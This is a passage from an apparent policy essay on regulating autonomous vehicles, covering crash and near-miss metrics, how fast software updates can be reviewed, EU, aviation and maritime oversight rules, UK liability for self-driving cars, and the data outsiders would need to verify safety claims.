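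The International Transport Forum recommends that makers report the distance driven and the conditions along with their crashes, and suggests that near misses may be relevant too. The European Commission has tested whether measures of danger could give such early warnings. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, it used a US dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle in front separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, which means it would rank a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is promising, but the data came from human drivers. The measure might wrongly rate a planner as dangerous if it follows closely but reacts within a tenth of a second.

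States can act faster than NHTSA because they control permission to operate. California's freeway ban on Waymo, for example, came before the national recall. But regulators mostly use these powers after a failure, and some failures injure people.

### Does approval freeze the design?

Carmakers argue that detailed rules would stop them from improving their cars. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warns that heavy documentation can "freeze specifications" and slow updates. It supports the UN rules in general but opposes any review before release in the United States. It also says that no country yet has the expertise to assess safety cases in the depth the draft envisages. State licensing officials, represented by AAMVA (2026), also favour performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones.

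The strength of this argument depends on how long a review takes. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles a month and, at Waymo's injury rate, has 6.7 injury crashes a month. If a good update would prevent a tenth of them, delaying it by three months allows two more injury crashes. If a bad update triples the rate for two weeks before anyone notices, it adds 6.7. Assuming a review catches every bad update, a three-month review prevents more injury crashes than it causes only when nearly a quarter of updates are bad. For a one-week review, the threshold is just over 2%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that regulators and makers should argue about speed as much as principle. A regulator with its own simulator and a secret set of test scenarios could probably finish a review in a week, but one that reads a new safety case from beginning to end could not.

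Under UN vehicle regulations, a manufacturer generally has to notify the authority when it changes an approved type, and the authority decides whether the approval still holds. This process suits a new brake better than a network that changes every few weeks. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed auditing how a company manages its AI, including its data, testing, change control and monitoring, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers would then not need a new approval for each new AI model.

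The weakness of this proposal is that a maker can follow a good process and still release a bad model. An auditor could have confirmed that Waymo tested its August 2025 release, but not discovered that the tests had missed the school-bus fault. A sensible compromise would be for regulators to audit the process and require each retrained model to pass a short set of tests that the maker has never seen. They would do a full review only for bigger changes, such as driving on freeways for the first time.

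### Human oversight in European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and, where appropriate, stop them. But Article 2 exempts products covered by several older safety laws, including those for road vehicles and civil aviation, from Article 14 and most of the rest of the Act. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes future technical rules under those laws.

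For cars and aircraft, the oversight duty is therefore an instruction to future rule-writers. Its scope is also unclear. David Fernández Llorca and colleagues argue, in a paper summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, that automated vehicles make it harder to distinguish components that operate the vehicle from components that keep it safe. The Act's high-risk category depends on that distinction. Even if Article 14 applied, it wouldn't require a person to watch every decision. A control room that could stop the whole fleet might be enough.

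### A frozen network in the air, a captain on shore

Aviation regulators have been more cautious. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only networks that stay fixed after the agency approves them, so a retrained network needs new evidence before it flies. The developer must define the conditions in which the network will work, show that its data cover them, document the training and test the result on data the network has not seen. It must then show that the version on the aircraft's computer behaves like the one it trained. That last step would also be useful for cars, where a small model often has to imitate a large one.

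The guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them, and leaves more autonomous ones for later. EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. Applicants have to explain their systems to the regulator, but not necessarily to the public. The ACAS X standards, for example, leave out the reward function.

The International Maritime Organization's voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships sets goals and leaves much of the method to the designer. The organisation plans to make a version of the code mandatory from 2032. The code still requires every ship to have a human master who is responsible for it, though the master may be on shore. Road law has given up the equivalent rule. A master who cannot see the ship will need good information and enough time to act on it, or her role may mainly be to take the blame when something goes wrong.

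### Who answers for an empty car

Most traffic law assumes that someone is driving. Tina Sever and Giuseppe Contissa find that this leaves responsibility uncertain in the United States and several European countries when the driver's seat is empty, according to The Regulatory Review. They want clearer rules on how manufacturers, software suppliers and operators share liability.

Suppose a robotaxi built by Stellantis, running Wayve's software on Uber's network, injures a cyclist. Wayve trained the planner, Stellantis fitted the sensors, and whoever runs the service decided where the car would go, so each could plausibly blame the others. A British paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs considers letting suppliers get a driving system approved separately from the car. This would avoid repeating the assessment for every car model, but the paper warns that suppliers might withhold information and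 that legal responsibility could become unclear.

The UK's answer is to require one company to accept responsibility before the car is authorised. The International Transport Forum explains that this "authorised self-driving entity" may be the carmaker, a software designer or a joint venture. Under the 2024 Act:

- The authorised entity is responsible for how the car drives itself, and the government can fine it or withdraw the authorisation.
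- If the car has no human in charge on board, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.
- A person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, but must take over when properly prompted.
- Giving false safety information to the regulator, or withholding it, can be a crime.

Compensation is handled separately. Under an Act of 2018, the insurer pays the injured person first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The injured person doesn't have to prove that a neural network was defective, which would be expensive and perhaps impossible. In much of the United States, a victim may have to prove a defect or show that the company was negligent. Since July 2026, though, police in California have at least been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

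Remote staff complicate this. Another British paper on GlobalAutoRegs proposes separate legal categories for remote driving and remote assistance. Under that proposal, the assistant in Austin who gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus would count as assisting, not driving. It would be fairer to hold the company responsible for both the car and the assistant, since it trained both and decided how much the car should rely on the assistant's answer.

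### What an outsider would need to see

Makers have legitimate secrets, and an independent reader could examine some of this material in confidence. But anyone who wants to check a claim that a fleet minimises harm would need the following:

- **Exposure.** Miles driven, by software version, type of road and conditions, with the crashes and near misses in each. Without them, a safer planner looks the same as an easier route.
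- **Who was hurt.** Injuries to cyclists, pedestrians, passengers and other drivers, counted separately.
- **The objective.** The cost function or reward, with its weights. For a planner trained by imitation, the rules for choosing recordings and the distances that the finished cars actually leave when they pass people.
- **The human comparison.** How the maker defined a careful driver, including the speed at which that driver approaches a hazard.
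- **Interventions.** How often a separate check rejected a path or a remote assistant answered a question, and what happened next.
- **Results before and after retraining.** Scores on tests that the maker did not choose, including situations where the new model does worse.

Crash counts and mileage are enough to test whether a fleet injures fewer people than human drivers do. Calling the harm minimal is a much stronger claim, because it means no available alternative would have done less harm. A car that injures half as many cyclists as human drivers do might injure a quarter as many if it gave them another 20 centimetres of room. To find out, an outsider would have to run the planner with different settings on the same streets, or examine the paths it evaluated and rejected. A company that won't permit either can still show that its cars are safer than human drivers, but it should stop calling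 the harm minimal.
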